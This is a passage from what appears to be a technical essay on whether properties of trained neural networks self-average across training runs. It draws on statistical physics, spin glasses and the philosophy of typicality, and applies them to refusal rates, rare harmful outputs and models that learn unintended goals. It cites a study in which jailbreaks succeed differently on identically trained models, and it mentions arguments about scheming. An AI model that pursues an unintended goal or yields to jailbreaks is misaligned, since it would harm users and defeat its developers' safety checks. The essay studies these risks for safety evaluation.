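- As N grows, the order parameters' starting values approach fixed numbers, and the average change per example comes to depend on the order parameters alone.
- Near the predicted path, this average change varies smoothly. Technically it is Lipschitz, which means that a small difference in the order parameters can change it only by a proportionally small amount.
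- The mean squared change from one example stays below a limit set by the current size of the order parameters, even far from the predicted path.

Under these conditions, the mean squared distance from the predicted path after tN examples is at most

4 · (1/N + l² + h²) · exp(4At),

where A is a constant and l and h are the errors still left in the first condition at finite N. For any fixed training time t, this goes to zero as N grows. But the bound also grows exponentially with t, so the guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. The real deviations may be much smaller.

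Reents and Urbanczik also show that if the limit on the size of changes holds only near the predicted path, almost every run still follows that path, but the ensemble average need not. They describe a random walk in which the squared length Q should rise smoothly from 0 towards 1. In extremely rare runs, the first step is so large that Q explodes, and those runs alone make the average of Q diverge as N grows. Q therefore converges in probability but is not self-averaging. The ensemble average would badly mislead someone training a single large system, who would almost certainly see the smooth rise.

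Their other counterexample breaks the smoothness condition. A perceptron starts with all its weights at zero, and on half of the steps, chosen at random, its input points exactly along the teacher's weights. If the first input points that way, the perceptron learns the task perfectly at once and never changes again. Otherwise it learns slowly, as it would from ordinary random inputs. The first input splits the ensemble into two halves that stay different however large N is. They concede that the example is artificial.

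The conditions cover most of the online learning models that physicists had studied by then, including multilayer networks trained by backpropagation on Gaussian inputs. Their main requirement is a set of order parameters whose number stays fixed as the system grows. No such set is known for how a language model learns to refuse a request.

### How much trained networks vary at finite width

Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated how much finite-width networks vary between initializations and compared the results with ensembles of trained networks. In one experiment they trained 1,000 two-layer tanh networks of width 256 on a single example. The average kernel and the average prediction at a test point closely followed the infinite-width theory, and the mean squared deviation of every order parameter fell as 1/n. The variance of the training error rose, then fell to zero as the networks fitted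 the example. Some variance remained at the test point, where training did not force the predictions to match, and it was smaller in networks that learned features more strongly. The theory also accurately predicted the variance in 500 lazy ReLU networks of width 100, trained on ten examples.

More training data increases the spread. In two-layer linear networks of width n trained on P unrelated examples, the total variance of the training errors is of order P/n, because each example adds variance of order 1/n. Once P is comparable to n, the leading-order calculation is no longer reliable. A modern language model trains on far more examples than it has neurons in a layer. The formula doesn't apply to it directly, because its examples are far from unrelated, but a large width alone does not guarantee a small spread.

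Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained eight six-layer convolutional networks at each of several widths on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. At equal training progress, the wider networks' predictions varied less between initializations. Narrow networks also learned more slowly, even after their predictions were averaged over the eight initializations. Rescaling time to correct for the difference in speed made the averaged training curves coincide. Finite width therefore causes two errors. Self-averaging reduces the scatter of individual networks around the average for their width (variance), but not the difference between that average and the infinite-width prediction (bias).

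The most realistic test is by Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, who trained image networks and transformers of many widths with the feature-learning scaling. They treated agreement between the widest networks as a sign that these had reached the infinite-width limit. The width needed for this depended on the task:

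| Task | Training | Width that comes close to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (five million small images) | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet (a harder set of photographs) | Four passes | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | One pass | About 4,000 |

For comparison, the language model GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. Besides matching in loss, wide networks gave nearly the same score to the correct answer on individual test items, and the distribution of signals across a layer's neurons had the same shape at different widths. In the image networks, this distribution had become clearly non-Gaussian during training, so the networks matched in what they had learned and not just in the randomness they started with.

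On ImageNet and text, however, narrow networks drifted away from wide ones as training went on, and wider networks stayed close to the limit for longer. Averaging many narrow networks did not close the gap, because their bias was much larger than their variance. Late in training, the remaining error shrank with width as a power law, but the exponent depended on the task and was far from that of the 1/n scaling in standard finite-width theory. When the networks trained repeatedly on a limited dataset, their fit to the training data did not converge even at the largest widths.

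These measurements of closeness are mostly averages over inputs, so they can miss differences in rare behaviour. If two networks' scores differ by 10 on one input in a million and are identical everywhere else, their root-mean-square difference is only 0.01. Two networks could therefore score as nearly identical and still differ in the rare harmful outputs that a safety team worries about.

A yes-or-no decision can differ between training runs even when the underlying score self-averages. Reents and Urbanczik note that a smooth function of self-averaging order parameters is also self-averaging, but a decision jumps at a threshold. Suppose a model refuses a prompt when some score is positive, and that over training runs the score is Gaussian with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2. Then 31% of runs produce a model that complies. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.02 at 100 times the width,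 fewer than one run in a million produces one. But prompts with average scores closer to zero will still get different decisions from different runs.

### Which neuron does what

In a wide network to which mean-field theory applies, the loss, the kernels and the distribution of neuron types all self-average. The argument for neuron types is the same as for the mean squared activity, because the share of neurons with some property, such as responding strongly to a certain input, is also an average over neurons. The number being averaged is 1 for neurons with the property and 0 for the rest. If each of 10,000 neurons independently has a 3% chance of being an edge detector, a network will have about 300 edge detectors, give or take 17.

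The ensemble cannot tell us which 300, because the neurons of a layer are interchangeable at initialization and each has the same 3% chance.

For common types of neuron, a list of types and their proportions is arguably most of what an explanation needs, since the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. A researcher who knows from theory that edge detectors should exist can search for them in a given network, and will then know which neurons to switch off. Such a list is much less adequate for rare types. If each neuron has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being of some type, a network of 10,000 neurons contains one such neuron on average, but 37% of networks contain none. The averaging argument therefore doesn't cover mechanisms that depend on one or two specialized neurons, even in a very wide network.

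### Many copies of one small mechanism

Ensemble statistics best describe how a single network computes when that network contains many copies of the same small circuit. In *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, Liu and Tegmark (2023) studied one-hidden-layer networks that learn y = x² using SiLU, a smooth version of the ReLU activation. They trained 1,000 networks with different seeds at each width.

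With only two hidden neurons, the final losses fell into several separate groups, which correspond to different solutions. In the best group, the two neurons are mirror images:

f(x) = v·σ(wx + b) + v·σ(−wx + b) + c.

Such a function has the same value at x and −x, as x² does, so the odd powers of x cancel. Training only has to bring the constant term to 0 and the coefficient of x² close to 1. One network had w = 0.830, b = −1.168, v = 5.686 and c = 3.154, which gives a constant term of about 0.003 and an x² coefficient of about 0.98. Liu and Tegmark call these successful pairs lottery tickets, because it depends on luck whether a narrow network ends up with one.

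In wide networks the separate groups merged into one, and the loss fell roughly as 1/n. In a network with 10,000 neurons, the neurons again came in mirror-image pairs. Liu and Tegmark propose that a wide network holds many tickets and averages them in its last layer. If m tickets have independent errors of equal size, averaging divides the squared error by m, and m grows with the width. As evidence, they found that a network of width 20 or 40 did about as well as the average of two networks half as wide. But a network of width 2 did far better than the average of two networks of width 1, because a single neuron cannot form a mirror-image pair.

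If this picture is right, the reflection-symmetric distribution of neurons over the ensemble directly describes the mechanism inside each wide network. Because of the redundancy, a researcher who switched off pairs one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. When 25 pairs contribute equally, switching off one removes only about 4% of their combined contribution.

The observation of mirrored pairs is more secure than the theory built on it, which Liu and Tegmark call questionable in an added note, though they stand by the experiments. When they split wide networks into pairs, the pairs made very similar errors, large and small in the same places. They estimated that networks of width 10, 30 and 50 contained only about one, two and three independent tickets. Averaging three independent tickets instead of one would cut the loss threefold, but a 1/n law requires a fivefold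 cut between widths 10 and 50, so something else presumably contributes, perhaps better tickets in wider networks. For some other target functions, the loss stopped falling at larger widths, as one would expect if all the tickets shared an error that averaging cannot remove.

### Are real networks finite versions of infinite ones?

Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones. Simon and colleagues named this belief the Discretization Hypothesis in April 2026. They compare a network to a weather simulation, which replaces a continuous fluid with a grid of points and gets closer to the true solution as the grid becomes finer. Width and depth would correspond to the fineness of the grid, and perhaps batch size, learning rate and dataset size would too. They acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it.

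The best theoretical support for this so far concerns width. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) asked in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* whether an infinitely wide network can learn things that no reasonably sized network can. They consider target functions of d binary inputs and call a resource polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of d. For d = 100, d³ is one million, while there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs. They proved that, for networks of fixed depth, an infinitely wide network can learn a family of targets from polynomially many examples if and only if networks of polynomial width can.

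They get from infinite width to finite width by keeping a polynomial number of representative neurons. They preserve these neurons' behaviour in the few directions where the data has shaped them, and replace it with fresh random noise in the other directions. The result matches the infinite network to within a small error at every input at once, which is much stronger than agreement on average. They go the other way by cloning a small network, replacing each neuron with many slightly different copies. The cloned network resembles Liu and Tegmark's picture of a wide network, in which many copies of a small mechanism work in parallel.

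The theorem is about the Bayesian posterior. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that ordinary training algorithms find this posterior, or that the widths involved are practical. The proof shows that a matching finite network exists, but not whether a particular training run would produce it.

There are several infinite-network limits, so any version of the hypothesis has to specify one. The lazy and feature-learning limits differ in whether hidden layers learn. Limits can also differ in how they treat depth. In networks where each layer adds a correction to a running total, theorists can scale the corrections by 1/L or 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. Simon and colleagues report that transformers converge to qualitatively different solutions in the two cases.

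According to Simon and colleagues, a general benefit from finite size that no other method could provide would refute the hypothesis. Vyas and colleagues found a possible example. When they trained networks repeatedly on images with half of the labels wrong, some averages of narrow networks outperformed averages of wider ones. But the wide networks were overfitting the wrong labels, and other methods, such as stopping training earlier, can also reduce overfitting, so this result probably doesn't refute the hypothesis. In ordinary training on fresh data, the results of Vyas and colleagues mostly support the hypothesis, at least for loss, typical predictions and kernels. The hypothesis has much less support for mechanisms that involve few neurons, and the proposed test would not detect a failure there, because two networks can perform equally well but work differently inside.

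Another difficulty is that developers usually train larger models on more data, so the relevant limit may be one in which width and data go to infinity together. Vyas and colleagues held the amount of training fixed as the networks widened, and they say they make no claim about what happens when both grow. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's linear networks, the variance is of order P/n for P examples and width n, so doubling both would leave it about the same.

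## When large networks still differ from one another

An observable self-averages when it combines many nearly independent contributions, such as those of the neurons in one wide layer. Depth and training can make these contributions depend on one another, and some observables combine only a few contributions. In either case, two networks from the same ensemble can differ substantially, however large they are.

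### Depth compounds chance differences

In one random ReLU layer of width 256, the mean squared activity has a relative spread of 14% between networks. A deep network compounds this spread. If the weights are Gaussian with variance 2/n, each layer multiplies the mean squared activity by a random factor with mean 1 and relative variance 5/n, and the factors of different layers are independent. The logarithm of the activity after L layers is then a sum of L independent terms, so

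Var(log activity) ≈ 5L/n.

With 32 layers of width 256, this variance is 0.63, so the standard deviation is 0.79, which corresponds to a factor of e^0.79 ≈ 2.2 between networks. Making the network ten times wider reduces the factor to 1.3, but making it ten times deeper as well brings it back to 2.2. The spread does not shrink if depth and width grow with L/n fixed.

The average also stops being representative of a typical network. Each factor averages 1, so the ensemble mean stays constant, but the logarithm of the activity falls by an average of 5/(2n) per layer. The median network has 73% of the mean activity at L/n = 1/8 and only 8% at L = n. A few networks with very large activity keep the mean from falling.

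*Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2024) proves that the ratio L/n plays the same role in tanh networks. To leading order, the normalized fourth, sixth and eighth cumulants of a neuron's signal are proportional to L/n, (L/n)² and (L/n)³, so a random network that is both wide and deep need not be close to a Gaussian process. The correlation between the squared signals of two neurons in the same layer is also proportional to L/n, so it persists if depth and width grow together. Hanin made rigorous several ideas first derived less formally in Roberts and Yaida's book, which grew out of joint work with Hanin. It remains a conjecture that the signal converges to its own limiting distribution for each fixed L/n.

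This effect is probably modest in large language models. GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288. A plain ReLU network of that size would have a spread of about 20%, and transformers also contain normalization steps that rescale the signals. Besides, anyone who has the network can measure its activity by running it once.

### Tiny differences that training magnifies

In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla analysed a student network with K hidden neurons that learns to imitate a teacher network of the same size. Each training example is new and has N random inputs. Both networks add up the outputs of their hidden neurons, so the student only has to learn its input weights. The main order parameters are the overlaps between each student neuron's weights and each teacher neuron's weights.

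At the start, these overlaps are random numbers of order 1/√N, or about 0.001 for a million inputs. The student first learns what the teacher's neurons have in common. All its neurons move towards the same mixture of teacher neurons, until each has an overlap of 1/√(K(2K−1)) with every teacher neuron, which is 0.26 for K = 3. The error then plateaus because training pushes each student neuron equally towards all the teacher neurons.

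The balance is unstable, like that of a ball on a ridge. If a student neuron overlaps slightly more with one teacher neuron than with the others, training increases that overlap and reduces the rest. An excess r grows as

r(t) = r(0) · exp(ηt/τ), where τ = (π/2K) · (2K−1)^(1/2) · (2K+1)^(3/2).

Here η is the learning rate and t is the number of examples divided by N. For K = 3, τ is about 21.7. Eventually each student neuron comes to match a single teacher neuron, and the error falls to zero. Saad and Solla started one calculation with overlaps no larger than 10⁻¹², and the student neurons still specialized.

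Larger networks start with smaller differences, but these differences grow exponentially, so the plateau lengthens slowly with network size. Going from 10,000 inputs to a million cuts the initial differences from 0.01 to 0.001 but lengthens the plateau, measured in t, by only about half. *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2020) describes the same logarithmic dependence on size and adds that random fluctuations usually make finite networks leave the plateau earlier than the infinite-size equations predict. The escape does not depend on the details of the model. *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques* (2019) finds one unstable direction in a network with two ReLU neurons, along which each student neuron moves towards one teacher neuron and away from the other. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law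 Data Spectra* (2024) derives an exponential escape for inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others.

This is consistent with the theorem of Reents and Urbanczik. Their bound on the mean squared distance from the predicted path is proportional to exp(4At)/N when the starting values are within about 1/√N of their limits. The bound vanishes as N grows for any fixed training time t, but escape from the plateau takes a time of order log N, and by then the bound may be too large to guarantee anything. If N goes to infinity first, the initial overlaps become exactly zero and the predicted path stays on the plateau forever, even though finite networks leave it.

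With K = 3, student neuron 1 ends up matching teacher neuron 1 in a third of runs and a different teacher neuron in the rest. Its final overlap with teacher neuron 1 is therefore either 1 or 0, with a relative variance of 2 at every N, so the overlap does not self-average. Averaging the weights of student neuron 1 over many runs gives an equal mixture of the three teacher neurons. Student neuron 1 had this direction on the plateau, but no fully trained student neuron has it. All runs still learn the same function, because the order of the hidden neurons doesn't affect their sum, so the loss does self-average.

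Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring quantities that don't depend on how the neurons are numbered. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, measure specialization by the best matching of student neurons to teacher neurons. They study networks whose width k grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Early in training, a few collective quantities describe how the student learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. Individual neurons specialize much later, after a time of order kʳ/(log k)ʳ⁻², where r is the degree of the first component of the activation function beyond the quadratic. Zhou and colleagues could predict when specialization begins, but they found no small closed set of equations for what follows.

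Random initialization can also determine whether a network learns its task. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, trained a network with two hidden ReLU neurons to tell apart two clusters of points centred at μ and −μ. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the network needs one neuron with a positive output weight and another with a negative one. With probability 1/2, both output weights start with the same sign, and the trained network then misclassifies half of the points. This probability stays at 1/2 as the input dimension goes to infinity.

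In a harder version, the clusters at μ and −μ belong to one class and those at ν and −ν to the other. A network with four hidden neurons needs one neuron for each cluster. If each neuron lands on a cluster at random, the chance of covering all four is 4!/4⁴ = 3/32. Ben Arous and colleagues derived this success rate, and 500 simulated runs matched it. The other 29/32 of runs end with a poor classifier. Adding input dimensions doesn't help, but the failure probability goes to zero as the hidden layer widens. The same calculation gives a failure probability of about 1% with 20 neurons.

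### Runs that learn different rules

Extra neurons help in the cluster task because different neurons can handle different clusters, but they don't necessarily help when the possible solutions are competing rules. Suppose half of all runs learn rule A and half learn rule B, at every width. On an input where A gives 1 and B gives 0, the ensemble mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 however wide the networks are, so the mean function follows neither rule.

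*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of split in small transformers that learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fit two rules. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, while the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both turn "the dog can swim" into "can the dog swim?", but they disagree on "the dog that has eaten can swim", which the linear rule turns into "has the dog that eaten can swim?" On test sentences where the rules disagree, a model scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear one.

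They trained 80 models per setting, varying only the seed. In the rest of the training text, some sentences favoured the hierarchical rule and others favoured the linear rule. When 90% of these sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models were individually more consistent but differed more from one another. Even when all these sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, some runs learned the linear one, perhaps because the sentences were not diverse enough.

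For other skills, some runs succeed and others fail, but larger models eventually all succeed. Zhao and colleagues trained models on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster. As the models grew, the most common outcome jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could easily mistake this gradual change for a sudden breakthrough at a particular size.

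Sceptics of such breakthroughs often attribute them to all-or-nothing scoring. To test this, Zhao and colleagues took a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights 80 times, and continued training each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When the exam questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format, while the others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The two groups also appeared in the loss on the correct answers, which has no threshold. The ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster, so it did not reveal the split. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format in every run on the same mixture. The 80 copies shared most of their initial weights, so they may understate how much independently trained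 models differ.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied language models trained from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. One test was whether a model could continue a repeated sequence of digits. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models did at each of the 160 million and 410 million sizes. The training step at which a model learned the skill varied with the seed, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

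The skill appeared abruptly, when attention heads learned to attend to the previous item and to copy from earlier in the sequence. Baherwani and colleagues confirmed that these attention patterns mattered by inserting those of 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the skill appeared, which recovered most of the performance. Because the mechanism depends on a small number of components, summing over neurons does little to smooth out variation between networks.

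When a share p of runs succeed, the relative variance of success is (1−p)/p. It is 1 when half of runs succeed and about 0.01 when 99% do. Success at a skill can therefore become self-averaging as models grow, but only because nearly all runs reach the same outcome, and theorists cannot assume that this will happen without studying the task. Ten runs are also too few to show that it has happened, because if each run had a 25% chance of failing, all ten would still succeed about 6% of the time.

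### When the average is stable but the states are not

In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a spin glass, one important quantity self-averages and another does not, even at infinite size. A spin glass is a magnet in which some pairs of spins tend to align and others to oppose each other, in a fixed random pattern, and no arrangement satisfies every pair. In this model, all pairs of the d spins interact, with independent random strengths. The free energy per spin is −(log Z)/(βd), where Z is the partition function and β the inverse temperature. It self-averages because each of the roughly d²/2 interactions has only a tiny effect on it.

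At low temperature, the likely arrangements of a large spin glass fall into many separate groups, called pure states, though a few carry much of the probability. The overlap q = (1/d) Σᵢ sᵢs′ᵢ measures how similar two arrangements s and s′ from the same sample are. It is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. The distribution of q is not self-averaging, so two samples with almost identical free energy per spin can have very different distributions of q.

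A pure state with free energy F has a probability proportional to exp(−βF). Suppose two states dominate a sample and βF is lower by 1 for the first. The first state then has a probability of 73% and the second 27%. In another sample, βF may be lower by 1 for the second state, which reverses these probabilities. With a million spins, a difference of 1 in βF changes the value per spin by only one millionth, but it still determines which state is more likely.

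Giorgio Parisi's solution of the model gives the size of the remaining variation. Let p be the probability, averaged over samples, that two arrangements have an overlap above some threshold. The probability in individual samples varies around p with variance p(1−p)/3. For p = 1/2, the standard deviation is 0.29, even in the infinite limit.

If we treat the training data as the fixed interactions of a spin glass and the weights as its spins, nearly every large dataset could give the same average loss even though different datasets favour different kinds of solution. The spin-glass example shows that a self-averaging free energy does not guarantee a self-averaging mix of solutions, though language models may not behave like spin glasses.

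### Martin's hypothesis about overfitting

Self-averaging can also fail at a critical point, where a system is on the verge of changing phase. Martin (2026) explains in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* that a large magnet normally contains many nearly independent regions, whose differences average out. At the critical point of a disordered magnet, correlations extend across the whole system, so the magnet may contain only a few independent regions, however large it is.

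In the same paper, from November 2026, Martin proposes that overfitting in neural networks is a loss of self-averaging. The proposal concerns the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N, where W is one layer's N × M weight matrix. In many well-trained networks, the density of the largest eigenvalues falls roughly as λ^(−α), and the best layers often have α close to 2. Such a power law has a finite mean only if α > 2. At α = 2 or below, a few of the largest eigenvalues can dominate the average, so the average may not converge as the layer grows. Martin therefore hypothesizes that α = 2 is the boundary between good learning and overfitting.

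The main experimental support comes from Prakash and Martin's *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026). They trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for up to ten million steps. Accuracy on new images peaked after about a million steps and then fell, while accuracy on the training images stayed nearly perfect. At various points during training, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and compared the shuffled matrix's eigenvalues with those expected of a random matrix. Unusually large eigenvalues, which they call correlation traps, were almost absent until accuracy on new images began to fall, and then multiplied. Two small transformers showed the same pattern. In the image network, penalizing large weights reduced both the number of traps and the drop in accuracy.

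The timing is suggestive, but counting traps in one network's weights does not measure how much networks differ from one another. Prakash and Martin also acknowledge that some traps are harmless. In the image network, α fell below 2 only after the first traps appeared, which Martin attributes to the traps distorting the fit. A more direct test would be to train many networks of several sizes into the overfitting phase and check whether the variation between them stops shrinking as network size increases.

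Even if the hypothesis is right, overfitting would be only one of several causes of the differences between networks. Saad and Solla's student networks see each example only once, so they cannot overfit, yet which neuron plays which role still varies from run to run.

### Where alignment-relevant properties fall

Averaging a model's refusal rate over a broad set of prompts does not make it self-averaging, because averaging over inputs does not remove a difference between runs that affects every input. If one training run produces a model that is slightly more cautious on every prompt, testing it on a million prompts will measure its refusal rate very precisely but give no information about the next run. The refusal rate self-averages only if the underlying tendency to refuse does. That tendency might self-average if it depends smoothly on kernels or on other averages over many neurons, but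 it might not if it depends on a few attention heads that some runs develop and others don't. Separately trained models do differ in what they refuse.

The response to a single borderline prompt is less likely to self-average, because a small variation in the underlying score can change a yes-or-no decision.

Rare failures magnify small variations even more. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever a safety score falls below a threshold. If the score is Gaussian over inputs and its mean is above the threshold by a margin of 5 standard deviations, the model fails on about 3 inputs in 10 million. If this margin varies by 5% between runs, a model with a margin of 4.75 fails 13 times as often as one with a margin of 5.25. To reduce the variation in the failure rate to about 10%, the margin would have to vary by only 0.4%. If the margin's spread falls as 1/√n, that takes about 170 times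 the width. The failure rate in this example eventually self-averages, but perhaps not at any width a developer could afford.

If two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere, the choice between them most resembles the choice between the two grammar rules. The variation between runs in such a choice need not shrink with width. The evidence from small models is mixed. Larger models all learned to answer in the exam format, but larger grammar models split more sharply. More varied training data might make one goal dominate, as developers would hope, but the grammar experiments did not test this.

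Even then, the usual definition of self-averaging can hide a rare outcome. If 99% of runs produce a model with the intended goal, the relative variance of having that goal is about 0.01, so almost any run looks representative. But the relative variance of having an unintended goal is 99 for the same runs.

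## Inferring from most networks to this one

If 99% of training runs produce a model with the intended goal, a developer that has trained one model will want to conclude that its model has that goal too. Physicists routinely reason this way about gases. Very few of the possible arrangements of the air molecules in a room would leave half of it empty, so physicists expect the air in any particular room to fill it. Philosophers of physics disagree about what this kind of reasoning achieves, and much of their debate also applies to networks.

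### What "typical" means

A property P is typical in an ensemble if all but a very small share of the ensemble has it:

μ(networks with P) ≥ 1 − ε,

where μ is the ensemble's probability measure and ε is a small positive number. Frigg (2010), in *Why Typicality Does Not Explain the Approach to Equilibrium*, uses a definition of this form and notes that typicality is always relative to a set, a property and a measure. A network can therefore be typical in its loss and atypical in its refusals. The everyday word is looser. Badino, in *How Typical!*, separates typicality as "vast majority" from typicality as "best exemplar", and only the vast majority matters here.

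Typical values can be far from the average. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one prize of $1,000, the average payout is $1 per ticket, but 999 tickets win nothing. Lazarovici (2020) observes in *Typicality as a Way of Reasoning in Physics and Metaphysics* that an expected value is a good prediction only when large deviations from it are unlikely.

If a quantity self-averages, it is close to its ensemble mean in nearly all large enough networks, so being close to the mean is typical. But a property can be typical without self-averaging. In the earlier example of random networks with one hidden layer, an output's average over inputs does not self-average. It still lies within three standard deviations of zero, between −2.4 and 2.4, in 99.7% of wide networks. Typicality also applies to yes-or-no properties and to networks of one fixed size.

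How small ε must be depends on the subject. Goldstein, in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, considers a gas of 10²⁰ molecules confined to one half of a box. Letting the gas spread through the whole box doubles the volume of possible states for each molecule, so the total volume is multiplied by 2 to the power 10²⁰. Crane and Wilhelm (2019), in *The Logic of Typicality*, suggest that ε may be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for physicists studying gases and 10⁻⁴ for biologists studying how cells transport sodium. For the trained networks of the previous section, a realistic ε is often a few per cent.

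*Foundations of statistical mechanics and the status of the Born rule* (2019) criticizes the whole notion, asking how small is small enough and why ordinary probability will not do. Lazarovici answers that nobody picks the initial state of the universe at random, so it is unclear what it would mean to call that state improbable, but clear what it means for most possible states to have some property. This dispute largely disappears for networks, because a program draws the starting weights at random and μ is therefore a probability in the ordinary sense. A developer can state the probability, and should, since a 1% risk and a 0.0001% risk call for different precautions even if both count as "very small".

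### Does "almost all" explain "this one"?

When someone removes the wall that confines a gas to half of a box, the gas spreads out. Goldstein, following Ludwig Boltzmann, explains that this happens because the gas is spread out in nearly all the microscopic states available to it. The laws of motion, or the starting state, would have to be "ridiculously special" for the gas not to reach one of these states reasonably quickly.

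Frigg objects that a gas does not move into a set of states merely because the set is large. In an example he borrows from Jos Uffink, the states that one gas passes through over its whole future form a single curve, which has zero volume in the space of possible states. Nearly all states therefore lie off the curve, but the gas never leaves it. Whether a gas moves from rare states to common ones depends on its dynamics, which cannot be inferred from a comparison of volumes.

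Werndl and Frigg (2012), in *Demystifying Typicality*, try to supply the missing step. They argue that typical gases have nearly ergodic dynamics, defining "typical" by a topology on the possible laws of motion, and that typical starting states therefore reach equilibrium and stay there. Their later survey, *Equilibrium in Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics* (Frigg and Werndl, 2022), describes an approach that defines equilibrium as the large-scale state in which a system spends at least a share α of its time, for all but a share ε of starting points. This lets them derive equilibrium's large volume from the system's behaviour, instead of using the volume to explain the behaviour. They prove that equilibrium occupies at least α(1 − ε) of the space of states, which is about 89% when α = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

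The same order makes sense for networks. Suppose 99% of the weight settings that fit some training data implement a harmless rule. Gradient descent could still end in the other 1% on every run if those settings were closest to the usual starting weights. The same problem affects arguments for and against scheming that count the goals a model might have learned.

Even if the dynamics are right, it is debatable whether typicality explains the behaviour of one particular system. Frigg takes up Lawrence Sklar's point that the rarity of exceptional starting states does not show that this system started in an ordinary one. If it did, that state and the laws of motion already explain what happened, regardless of how many other states would have led to the same result.

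Wilhelm (2019), in *Typical*, holds that typicality facts are explanatory, both in everyday life and in physics. Lazarovici gives the example that once we know why nearly all ravens are black, we don't need a further explanation of why the raven above the door is black, though a white one would need its own explanation. He adds that explaining an event by its full microscopic history would be needlessly detailed, and would amount to saying that the event happened because the world's history was such that it happened.

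Lazarovici's defence is more convincing for gases than for networks. No one can or needs to track 10²⁰ molecules, but engineers can read and change any weight in a network. A safety team often wants to know why a particular model refuses a request so that it can make the refusal more robust. Knowing that most training runs produce models that refuse doesn't help with that. However, an expectation about how a model will behave is useful for deciding whether to deploy it, even without an explanation. Frigg accepts that if a behaviour is typical, we are justified in believing that it occurs most of the time.

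### The argument in premises

Wilhelm, in *The Typical Principle*, turns such expectations into a rule. Suppose a proposition is true in nearly all the physically possible worlds that are compatible with your total evidence, and your evidence supports this fact. Then, according to the rule, you should believe the proposition. For a network, the corresponding argument is:

1. We have specified a probability distribution μ over networks.
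2. Under μ, a share of at least 1 − ε of networks has property P.
3. This network is a draw from μ.
4. We know nothing about this network that marks it as an exception.
5. We should therefore expect it to have P, with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

If the premises are true, the conclusion is reasonable. In practice, each premise can fail.

### Choosing the distribution

Choosing a measure is a long-standing problem in physics. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) asks for a measure that is not contrived and that stays the same as the system evolves, since what counts as typical should not change over time. Frigg replies that a system may have several such measures, and that a set that is tiny under one could be large under another. Lazarovici thinks this rarely matters, because the majorities in physics are so large that every reasonable measure leads to the same conclusion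 about what is typical.

Training changes the measure over networks, so a property that is typical at initialization can be absent from every trained network. In a network with a single weight w, a loss of w²/2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each training step multiplies w by 0.9. If w starts at a random value between −1 and 1, it is initially farther than 0.001 from zero in 99.9% of runs. After 100 steps, it is within 0.00003 of zero in every run.

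Selecting the networks that fit the training data can have an equally drastic effect. If a property fails in only one random network in a million, and fewer than one in a million fits the data, the property could fail in every network that fits. For example, almost no random network can write an English sentence, but every commercial language model can.

μ must therefore be the distribution that the actual training process produces. *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) makes a similar demand of physics: whatever a measure classes as typical should have probability one under every starting distribution that might apply to the system. Physicists have to guess at these distributions. Machine-learning engineers are better off, because they wrote the code that draws the starting weights. What they lack is a way to calculate the distribution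 that results after trillions of words of training, except in special cases such as the frozen-kernel limit.

Training also includes randomness that the code does not control. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, repeated a training run with the same seed on their own hardware and software. The new models were barely more similar to the original than models trained with other seeds were, at least in which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) worked on them.

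### The harm is in the remainder

Physicists can ignore the exceptions because they are so rare. Boltzmann compared one of his critics to a dice player who knows that he could roll a thousand ones in a row, has never seen it happen, and concludes that the dice must be loaded. The probability of rolling a thousand ones in a row is about 10⁻⁷⁷⁸. By contrast, an exception that occurs in 2% of training runs is about as likely as drawing the ace of spades from a pack of cards.

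The exceptions can also account for most of the expected harm. If 99% of runs produce a model that does one unit of harm over its lifetime and 1% produce a model that does 10,000 units, the rare models contribute about 99% of the expected harm, which a report on typical models would leave out.

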